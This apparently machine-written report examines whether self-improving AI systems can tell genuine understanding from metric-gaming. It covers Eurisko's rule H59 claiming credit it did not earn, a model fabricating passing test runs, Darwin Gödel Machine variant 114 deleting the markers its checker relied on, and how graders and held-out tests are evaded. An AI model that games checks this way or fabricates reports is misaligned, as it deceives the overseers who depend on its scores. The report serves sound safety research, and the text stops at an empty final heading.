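# Whether self-improving AI systems can tell real understanding from metric-gaming in what they have learned

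## What a self-improving system stores, and why its score cannot show that it understands

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes its own notes, code, tools or weights and keeps the changes that seem to help. Researchers have built such systems since at least the early 1980s. Most recent ones start from a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code and operate other software. In many of them, the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed, and the system instead changes the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The system uses a score to choose which changes to keep. That score can rise because the system has learned something true about its tasks, or because it has found a way to raise the score without doing them. The practical question is whether the system can distinguish these two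 cases in its own stored knowledge, or whether doing so requires outside checks.

### The improvement loop

A self-improving system proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, and uses the score to decide whether to keep it. Often it also writes down why the change worked, and this note is added to its prompt the next time it looks for an improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which starts as a language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for reading and editing files. In each round, a part of the program called the "meta agent" receives the location of the program's code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left. It can rewrite any of that code, including its own. The new version is then scored and archived, and later versions descend mostly from archived versions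 that have high scores and few offspring so far. Some versions added a memory of what had worked. In the main experiments, the program could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents.

Stored knowledge is whatever a self-improving system keeps from past attempts and uses later. It includes raw experience (step-by-step records of attempts), condensed experience (lessons or summaries drawn from those records), causal hypotheses, plans, skills and rewritten code. The metric is the score the system uses to decide what to keep, and the grader is the program, model or person that assigns it. The goal is what the people who chose the metric wanted it to measure. Development tasks are tasks whose scores help determine which changes to make. Held-out tasks are not used to choose any change, version or setting, so they come closest to testing the system on something it has not seen.

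A metric becomes a worse guide to a goal when it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. For example, a call centre might count calls closed per hour. While nobody's pay depends on the count, it is a fair guide to how many customers get help, because capable staff do well on both. Once bonuses depend on it, the quickest way to earn one is to hang up on difficult callers. Raising the metric without progress on the goal is metric-gaming, and it requires no intent. A loop that tries changes blindly and keeps whatever scores best will also end up hanging up on callers, if it can make that change.

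Gaming often enters stored knowledge as a shortcut, a rule that works on the tasks seen so far because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany success in them. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of agents' memory, gives an example from simulated household chores. When the chore is to heat something, the agent's memory returns records of earlier heating chores, which mention a microwave. The heating chore is the reason both that these records appear and that going to the microwave is correct, but an agent can easily learn the rule "if the records mention a microwave, go to the microwave". This rule works on heating chores and fails when such a record appears during a different chore. Once the rule is in memory, every later retrieval returns it, and the actions it prompts produce new records that seem to confirm it.

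Current models still game their graders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In the tracker, the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

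The records that runs leave behind can also lead later agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A system's memory of its own past differs somewhat from a record shared among teammates, but it informs the next attempt in the same way.

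### What a causal note commits its holder to

A coding system might record that version 13 scored 55% and version 14 scored 62%, then add an explanation: "Version 14 scores higher because it reads the whole error message before editing." That explanation can turn out to be false, even though the record of the scores stays true whatever happens next.

If the explanation is right, version 14 should beat version 13 on debugging tasks outside the development set, at least where error messages carry useful information. It should also do better in cases where a high score doesn't guarantee that the goal was met. For example, the grader might run ten visible tests, and a person might then try the repaired program on inputs those tests leave out. A version that makes good use of error messages should gain on both, while one that has learned to produce the ten expected outputs gains only on the visible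 tests. If reading the error message causes the gain, deleting that step should remove the gain, and replacing it with a step that spends the same time reading an irrelevant file should not restore it. The philosopher James Woodward (2003) based his account of causation on interventions like these. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, while holding other routes to Y fixed, would change Y.

A note can meet some of these commitments and fail others. Version 14 may do better on new tasks and by any grader because the same edit happened to lengthen its time limit. Then the version is a real improvement, but the note is wrong about the cause. That error may not matter to someone who only wants a better program, but it matters to a system about to base its next ten changes on the note.

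Some notes are about the improvement procedure itself, such as "since round 20 the search has been choosing better experiments". The matching intervention is a swap test, which runs the earlier and later procedures on the same starting system with the same budget and compares what each produces. Without a shared starting system, the later procedure gets credit for having inherited a better one.

### Is that understanding?

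In this report, a system understands something if it stores a claim about it that stays correct after the tasks, the grader or the supposed cause changes. This definition is thin, and many philosophers would reject it.

Philosophers of science were wary of the notion of understanding for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel made explanation respectable again but remained wary of understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) helped revive the notion by arguing that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. For Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to grasp how the pieces of a body of information explain and support one another, and a person may come to that grasp by luck. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) disagrees about luck and argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm also argues that understanding is not transparent,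 meaning that people can think they understand something when they don't. If that holds for people, a system's report that it understands its own notes deserves no special authority either.

Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about its cause. A person who understands can also follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar but different case. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, likewise holds that one must grasp a correct explanation as well as possess it. A sentence in a memory file is an example of possession without grasp. But Strevens then explains grasp as roughly the ability to recognise instances of the properties in the explanation. On that account, a system grasps "error message" to the extent that it can pick one out in a format that is new to it.

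This brings the demanding accounts close to the view that understanding is just reliable ability across changed conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* has separate sections on accounts based on abilities, on manipulating a representation and on knowing causes. Kristian Barman, Henk de Regt and colleagues (2024) apply an ability view directly to machines, proposing to measure scientific understanding by what a person or a program can do. Ned Block (1981) raised the old objection to such views by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine can converse, but most people feel that it doesn't understand. Defenders can answer that no real table covers conditions its makers did not foresee, which is why their view requires ability across changed conditions. The two sides still disagree about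 what must go on inside a system that passes every such test. This makes little difference when deciding whether to trust a stored note, because a note that fails the tests also fails on the demanding accounts.

Explaining a concept correctly is weak evidence of being able to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, so examiners can pick a small set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in one of those ways would get entirely right. The paper calls this set a keystone. It works on a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours. Otherwise, the model can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

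"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests whether models can use the concepts they define correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when sorting examples from non-examples. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it scales errors on that task so that random guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, but wrote lines that did not rhyme and then recognised that they did not.

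The weak point is the claim about people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues measured no human baseline. They only give examples of mistakes that they judge a person who understood the concept would not make. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, though the paper describes scaling only the sorting task. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a related caution by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. A model that spots its own failed rhyme may have the concept but be unable to apply it.

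The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures a similar gap with fewer assumptions. It takes a model's accuracy at identifying what a character believes or feels and subtracts its accuracy at using that to predict what the character does. It reports both accuracies along with the difference, because the gap can be zero whether the model is good or bad at both tasks. Even if both papers are wrong about people, the accuracy of a sentence in a system's notes and the system's ability to act on it have to be tested separately.

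### Why more runs on the same tasks do not help

Bayes' rule shows what a test has to do. Take two hypotheses about a stored claim, that the system understands and that it games. Evidence changes the odds between them by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if it understands) / P(evidence if it games)

The system kept the claim because its scores on the development tasks rose, and any shortcut that survived the same selection also raised those scores. If each possible series of scores is as likely when the system understands as when it has learned a shortcut, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who began at even odds and saw only these scores would still be at even odds after a thousand runs.

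Exactly equal pass rates are an idealisation, but a difference between them need not favour understanding. Suppose a system that understands passes a development task 80% of the time, while one that exploits a flaw in the grader passes 95% of the time. A perfect score of ten passes in ten then has a likelihood ratio of (0.80/0.95)^10, or about 0.18, which lowers the probability that the system understands from 50% to 15%.

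A test on which the two hypotheses disagree behaves quite differently. Let understanding pass it 80% of the time and gaming 30%. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each failure by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Seven passes and three failures give

(0.8/0.3)^7 × (0.2/0.7)^3 ≈ 22

so even odds become 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Ten well-chosen tasks have done what a thousand runs could not.

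That 96% would fall to 71% with six passes and to 20% with five. It also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought gaming was nine times as likely as understanding would end at 71% after the same seven passes. Most of all, it depends on the estimate that a gaming system would pass 30% of the new tasks. If the new tasks resemble the old ones so closely that it would pass 60%, seven passes in ten yield a ratio of 0.94, which barely helps distinguish gaming from understanding. Evaluators usually report the pass rate, but much less often report how a gaming system would have done on the same tasks, which readers need to know to interpret the result.

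Shortcuts are often simpler than the truth, as the microwave rule shows, which is part of why learning systems find them first. So when a score fits a real regularity and a trick equally well, we can't assume that the real regularity is simpler and therefore more likely from the start.

The argument applies only to scores, and there is usually other evidence to examine. A person who opens the code of version 14 and finds the ten expected outputs typed into it needs no further tests to recognize gaming. Repeating the runs can show whether a rise of a few points was chance, but reproducing a gain on the development tasks does not show whether it came from understanding or gaming.

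### The fuel gauge

Whether the system can settle the choice by checking its own notes depends on the form of the check. In a well-known example from epistemology of a check that goes wrong, Jonathan Vogel (2000) imagined a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having looked into whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with that conclusion and decides that the gauge was right this time. She does this for weeks at every level of the tank, never finds an error, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

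If the gauge is in fact reliable, each step of her reasoning seems justified. Her belief about the tank comes from a reliable instrument, she can see the dial, and the rest is simple logic and generalisation. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen (2002) extended the objection to any theory on which a source can give knowledge before one knows that the source is reliable. In Bayesian terms, her two beliefs agree with probability 1 whether the gauge works or has been stuck for a year, so their agreement is no evidence that it works.

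Philosophers disagree about which step of this reasoning to reject, if any. Some say the driver never knew the tank was full, because she had no independent reason to trust the gauge. But requiring an independent reason threatens to rule out much other knowledge, because any evidence that our eyes are reliable seems to come through our eyes or through something we checked with them. Others accept that she knew the tank was full but reject the inference that the gauge is reliable. Michael Titelbaum (2010) calls what she did a "no-lose investigation", one that could not have counted against the gauge whatever its condition, and holds that no such investigation can support its conclusion. A few accept the reasoning. James Van Cleve (2003) argues that the alternative is scepticism, and Michael Bergmann (2004) finds circular support harmless for someone who has no doubts about the source but worthless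 for someone who does. We already have doubts about a system that may be gaming its metric, so its circular checks are worthless even on Bergmann's fairly permissive view.

Some self-checks are circular because the claim being tested produces the evidence for it. A system writes a note from a set of records, then shows the same model the note and the same records and asks whether they agree. Or it labels each past success "worked because of careful reading", then counts the labels fifty attempts later and reports strong support for careful reading.

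Running the development tasks again is not circular, because it produces new observations that could turn out badly. But a shortcut would be as likely to pass as real understanding, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass does not help distinguish them. This problem is easy to confuse with circularity, but fixing it requires tasks or a grader on which gaming would do worse, whereas a circular check needs an outcome that does not depend on the note.

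Asking a second model to grade falls somewhere in between, because graders can share a model's errors. Suppose the second grader confirms every sound note and 90% of unsound ones. Each confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.11, so reaching 22 to 1 would take about thirty confirmations, assuming the grader's mistakes are independent from one case to the next. If it makes the same mistake every time, only the first confirmation changes the odds.

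A driver can check her fuel gauge herself by pushing a dipstick into the tank, or by pouring in ten measured litres and watching the needle. A self-improving system can likewise check its note about what caused a gain by running its own held-out tasks, or by removing the supposed cause from its code and seeing whether the gain disappears. These checks work even though the system runs them, as long as it cannot alter the outcome. If it can edit the held-out tasks or the program that scores them, the result may be certain to agree with the note whether the note is true or false.

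## Eurisko: a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko is an early case in which a program's stored knowledge corrupted the record used to score it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University to learn by discovery. In *EURISKO* (1983), he reported its work on set theory, chip design and a wargame about space fleets. Much of what Eurisko learned was heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it rated each one by how useful it had been.

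### How the program rated its own rules

Eurisko kept its knowledge in records that Lenat called units, each with many named fields, or slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, had slots for the gun's accuracy at each range, the unit's creator, and two ratings from 0 to 1000. "Worth" rated how useful energy guns were on a ship. "MyWorth" rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko itself, for example in suggesting analogies without wasting computer time. Both ratings started at 500. Worth fell to 100 as ships with energy guns lost simulated battles, while MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko compared the gun with other weapons and found little.

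Heuristics were units too, so heuristics could edit other heuristics. One of them recommended trying to generalise any operation that had succeeded many times. This led Eurisko to work on a heuristic named H12, and another rule loosened H12's preliminary condition by changing an AND to an OR. The new version passed that condition much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each only with some probability and recorded how well it worked. It permanently kept one of them and a variant of another.

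Here the program was able to learn from its own records because nothing in the loosened rule affected the count of how often that rule was relevant. Rules could, however, alter the list of a conjecture's discoverers. Lenat doesn't give the formula for credit, but a heuristic evidently gained Worth when its name appeared as a discoverer of something valuable. Eurisko then preferred rules with higher Worth when other considerations were equal, so the ratings affected what it did next.

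### The rule that signed everything

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose three useful heuristics each lead to ten valuable conjectures, and a fourth adds its name to the list of contributors for all thirty. If every heuristic listed for a conjecture gets the same credit, the fourth ends up with three times as much as any of the others, even if the program would have made every conjecture without it.

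Eurisko's records did not show that H59 was worthless, because most of what they contained was right. The conjectures were valuable by the program's own criteria, and Eurisko based H59's Worth on the names attached to them. A heuristic that had helped make every one of those conjectures would have left the same names and earned the same Worth. The likelihood ratio between H59 having helped make the conjectures and having only been credited with them was therefore 1, and further conjectures would only have raised its rating.

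A deletion test would have shown whether H59 deserved its credit. If Eurisko had removed the rule and run the same tasks again, valuable conjectures should have kept appearing at about the same rate. Lenat does not report such a test, and in this case reading the rule and watching it run was enough to expose the problem. But he looked because the rating was so high. A rule that added its name to only one valuable conjecture in five might have settled at an ordinary rating and drawn no attention.

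The trick was harder to prevent than to spot because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also change any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, much as *Hyperagents* prevented the agent from modifying its evaluation in its main experiments. To stop H59, the protected code must have controlled which heuristics could enter a name as a discoverer, because H59 could corrupt the scoring formula's input without changing the formula. Even a correct list of contributors would not show whether each contribution had made any difference.

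Another heuristic, with the opposite fault, arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". It was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's fleet designs faced a test that none of its heuristics could edit, a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron. It was based on the game Traveller, and each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the fleet designs mostly decided who won. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships that was close to the optimum the game's designers had calculated.

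Eurisko altered its fleets, randomly at first, and had them fight in simulation. After a battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several rules that would each have favoured the winning design. It checked these rules against earlier recorded battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. This was a causal experiment because it separated features that had occurred together in the original winner.

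The program could still reach a good rule for a bad reason. Energy guns failed in the simulations because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Eurisko concluded instead that a weapon that can't hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, though range was not the gun's main problem. A designer could have used the rule to choose weapons well, but would have worked on the wrong problem if they had used it to improve the energy gun.

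By the 1981 tournament, the twenty large ships had become 96 smaller ones, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5 in the first exchange of fire, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, 46 ships faced 1. The fleet won all its rounds, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

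The opponents designed their own fleets and the organisers enforced the rules, so the victory was good evidence that Eurisko's simulator matched the game and that Eurisko's designs beat those of experienced players. It was weaker evidence about any particular heuristic, because the tournament scored only whole fleets.

Lenat openly acknowledged that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Whether this counts as metric-gaming depends on the goal. The trick was sound for winning a tournament, which was what Lenat wanted, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to learn how to crew a warship.

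The organisers then changed the rules, which gave Eurisko's knowledge a second test. Many of its specific design rules became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One of these was to go almost to an extreme. Using it, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the fleet that won in 1982. Most of the other ships in that fleet were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the previous year's fleet. A heuristic that fits both fleets can easily survive a change of rules, but it doesn't specify which extreme to choose, so Eurisko had to find that out by simulation.

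Lenat also steered the search. Each morning, after a night's run, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he "understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of machine time. A surviving heuristic's Worth therefore partly reflected Lenat's approval, and we can't tell from the tournaments which rules the program would have kept without him.

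They also can't show how much the learned heuristics added to the search. That would take a second run with the same simulator and machine time, in which the program saved winning fleets but drew no rules from them. Lenat argued that systematic or random search would probably fail, because each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could hold up to 100 different ships. This is a good argument against trying fleets blindly, but a weaker one against repeatedly altering the current winner. His closest comparison came from another task, a simulation of evolving animals, where he reported, without giving figures, that random mutation made almost no progress and mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress.

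Later retellings do not always match Lenat's account. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) describes Eurisko as "semi-voluntarily retiring" after its second win, whereas Lenat, in his 1983 paper, looks forward to the next tournament.

### Did AM discover number theory?

Lenat had already misjudged once which part of a program deserved the credit. Eurisko's predecessor, AM, was his doctoral project of the mid-1970s. It began with elementary set theory and 243 heuristics and arrived at natural numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers. Lenat attributed its power to the heuristics. After AM ran out of useful discoveries, he tried to remedy this by letting it discover new heuristics in the same way that it had discovered mathematics. The new heuristics were almost always useless or worse.

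The failure led Lenat to a different explanation of AM's success. AM defined each concept by a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The two-line test for a "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Many basic mathematical ideas can be written as short Lisp expressions, so small edits to one often produce another. Lenat now wrote that AM had been exploring small Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke".

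Arithmetic was even closer to AM's starting point. AM began with the concept of a bag, a collection that can hold the same item more than once. A bag of three identical items behaves much like the number three, and combining two bags adds their sizes, so Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic.

In *AM*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) raised a more basic doubt about whether the published account described the program at all. They called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In the introduction to their article, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they also criticised the field's habit of building a complex program and then publishing a "theory" of how it works that may not match the program in detail. The program's results then give the theory credibility it hasn't earned.

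Lenat granted many of the details. Several of the rules in his thesis had run as a single block of code, so counted that way, AM had about 150 rules instead of 243. But he maintained that he had described the program's control structure accurately. The published reply, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), shifts the emphasis from heuristics to representation, the form in which a program expresses its concepts. In it, they ask "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover.

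Some evidence supports the new explanation. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of edits produced fewer useful concepts. Eurisko tested the reverse change, from long pieces of code to short ones. Its heuristics were at first large blocks of Lisp, and most edits to them failed. Over six years Lenat divided the blocks among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics. But other parts of the program also changed during those years, and Lenat published no success rates from before and after. He also admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he used them to explain.

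In a post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it had behaved in novel and interesting ways, but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why. The obvious studies were to run AM without its heuristics, and to run it with the same mathematics written in a less convenient language. Without those studies, the most likely explanation is that Lisp placed much of number theory a few short edits from where AM began, though it did not contain number theory itself. Nobody knows how much the heuristics helped AM choose those edits.

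### The recovered source code

For decades, outside researchers could not run these studies because Lenat kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy of it or its predecessor, AM. In November 2023, after his death, the programmer White_Flame found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files by searching for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. They also include material on Traveller.

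In *EURISKO*, another user, seveno4, has since published a version that runs on a revived edition of the original Lisp system. White_Flame reports that it needed "almost no changes". It includes instructions for starting the program but doesn't reproduce H59, the fleets or the mathematical results. The files may also differ from the program behind the 1983 paper, because Lenat did much of his later work at Xerox in a saved memory image that has probably not survived. Even so, it may now be possible to run a version of Eurisko overnight and leave its ratings unchanged in the morning.

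## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers it was graded on

Like Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the code that writes its own records. In one experiment, a version of it earned a perfect score that way without solving the problem it was given. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Their system tests each rewrite on a coding benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

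### How the archive grows

The search starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running shell commands, and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from its archive of earlier variants. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, and the system tests the new variant on benchmark tasks. The variant enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

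The score matters later, when the system chooses parents. Each variant's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A variant that scores 50% and already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless variant that scores 20%. The search can therefore return to weak variants that it has rarely built on. This seems to help, because a search that always built on the best variant reached 39.7% on the main benchmark, compared with 50.0% for the full system.

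Most of what the system learns is stored as code. One successful change made the agent try again whenever its proposed fix was empty or altered only test files. This change rests on the claim that editing only a program's tests doesn't repair the program, which would hold under any sensible grader. Another change let the agent's editing tool replace a single piece of text instead of a whole file, and later variants inherited both changes.

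### How far the gains carried over

SWE-bench, the main benchmark, tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. Over one run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This was a strong result for 2025, since a leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same underlying model. But those tasks, all from three projects, had also guided the search, so the 50.0% is a development score.

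Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, provides better evidence. The system improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to score variants, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. If the final agent solved the same 19 of those 50 exercises again, it solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with 14% for the starting agent. The search had used few if any of those 175, so a good part of the gain was real.

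Zhang and colleagues also put other language models inside the starting agent and the final one:

| Benchmark | Substituted model | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench improvements clearly did not depend on the quirks of one model. The paper draws the same conclusion from Polyglot, but each gain there is about three exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance. The Polyglot search may mostly have found ways around the weaknesses of o3-mini, the model it used for testing.

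Switching programming languages was a harder test for shortcuts, because a trick that relies on a feature of Python should fail in Rust or Go. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent developed on all the languages, and much better than the starting agent.

### The invented test runs

When its prompt contained a long log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without running the tool. In one case it invented a run of six tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds, then explained that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs stayed in the agent's context, and the agent then carried on as if its changes had passed.

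Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 rounds to see whether the system could fix this. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever it actually ran a tool. A checking function looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating the log. Each variant attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the model invented no tool use, and a second if the model also used tools every time it was called. The variant's score was its average across the tasks, out of a maximum of 2.0.

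The researchers told the agent not to change the markers, and they hid the checking function from it. Variant 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent, the second of which removed the markers. The new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but in a structured entry without markers, so the checking function would not detect an invented call in the new format. The code comment reads "structured format instead of text markers", which looks like ordinary tidying. We can't tell from the change whether the model was trying to defeat the check, but it was metric-gaming either way.

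Variant 96 came second with a score of 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it had partly solved the problem without gaming the metric. Its ancestors improved the logging to make invented tool calls easier to detect. Several remedies then followed, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. This keeps false results out of the agent's context, but it doesn't make the model run its tests.

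This remedy resembles marker removal, because deleting the invented text also deletes what the checking function detects. But the remedy depends on whether a tool really ran, so it should still help under another grader, such as one that compares the text left in the agent's context with the operating system's record of commands. Variant 114's change would not improve the score under that grader.

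### What descendants inherit

The archive would record variant 114 as a program with a score of 2.0 whether it had fixed the problem or hidden it. Any child would start from the parent's whole program, without the markers. The child would also be less likely to repair the fault, because o1 looks for improvements in the logs of failed tasks, and a task wrongly scored as a success would not be among them.

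In the main experiments, the system never chose a variant with a perfect score as a parent. If that rule also applied here, variant 114 had no children. But the rule exists because a perfect variant has no room to improve. It offers little protection against gaming, because a variant whose trick worked on most tasks but not all would have been a favoured parent.

Some evidence suggests that faults of this kind persist. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the code changes from the system's main published runs. It flagged tampering in 63.1% of rounds, and 30% of the flagged edits were in code that records results or versions. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some from the first ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in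 their agents.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks a condition such as accurate record-keeping, regardless of intent or benefit. The 63.1% figure is also uncertain. In a test with planted edits, Luna caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of matched harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each independently at that rate, it would flag at least one 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so Luna may wrongly flag ordinary edits less often. It is easier to accept that early edits persist, since each agent copies its parent's code and nothing in the search removes an edit that doesn't hurt the score.

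Agents can also inherit good habits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured gaming in one lineage of self-improving agents, using 38 cases of a type of programming task that was not used to select them. The starting agent gamed 55% of the cases, a later one 39% and a still later one 32%, although the search had never scored agents on gaming. The study could not identify which code changes caused the decline, so nobody could yet keep those changes deliberately.

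### Keeping the grader out of reach

Zhang and colleagues found that the agent gamed the metric less often when it could not see the checking function, though they give no rates. Protecting the grader also prevents the crudest attack, which is rewriting the grader to always return a perfect score.

It did not stop variant 114, because the function relied on markers written by code the agent could edit. Eurisko's rule H59 had exploited the same weakness. The remedy is to protect the grader's inputs as well. If code outside the agent had recorded every tool call, removing the markers from the agent's own log would have either changed nothing or exposed a mismatch between the two records.

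Restricting an agent's access to its grader can hurt its performance when the grader also provides useful feedback. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that passing them required cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped agents from tampering with the tests, but they could still write code that recognised particular test cases.

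Even a grader that nobody can read or alter measures only some of what its designers care about. If the markers had been fully protected, a model could still have written "I ran the tests and they passed" in its own words, and the checking function would have found no markers in that sentence. The model could also have listed a folder's contents every time it was called, which would have earned the point for using tools without testing anything.

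A search can find such a blind spot by chance. If each new variant has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 150 variants does is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. Selection then favours that variant over lower-scoring ones that don't exploit the blind spot.

Held-out tests catch a lot of gaming. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on public tests with their scores on held-out ones. In 73.8% of attempts to optimise code for graphics chips, the public score rose without improvement on the held-out tests, and the same happened in 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. But *EvilGenie* (2025), which held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, found that agents often combined a general solution with a hack and so passed many of the held-out cases too. Language models that judged the agents' work detected gaming much better than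 the held-out tests did.

Another response is to change the grader during the search, so that a blind spot does not last the whole run. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this, and adopts a new grader only after checking it against ground truth that does not depend on any grader. The check can still miss a grader's errors on cases it does not cover.

### Tracing a variant's ancestry

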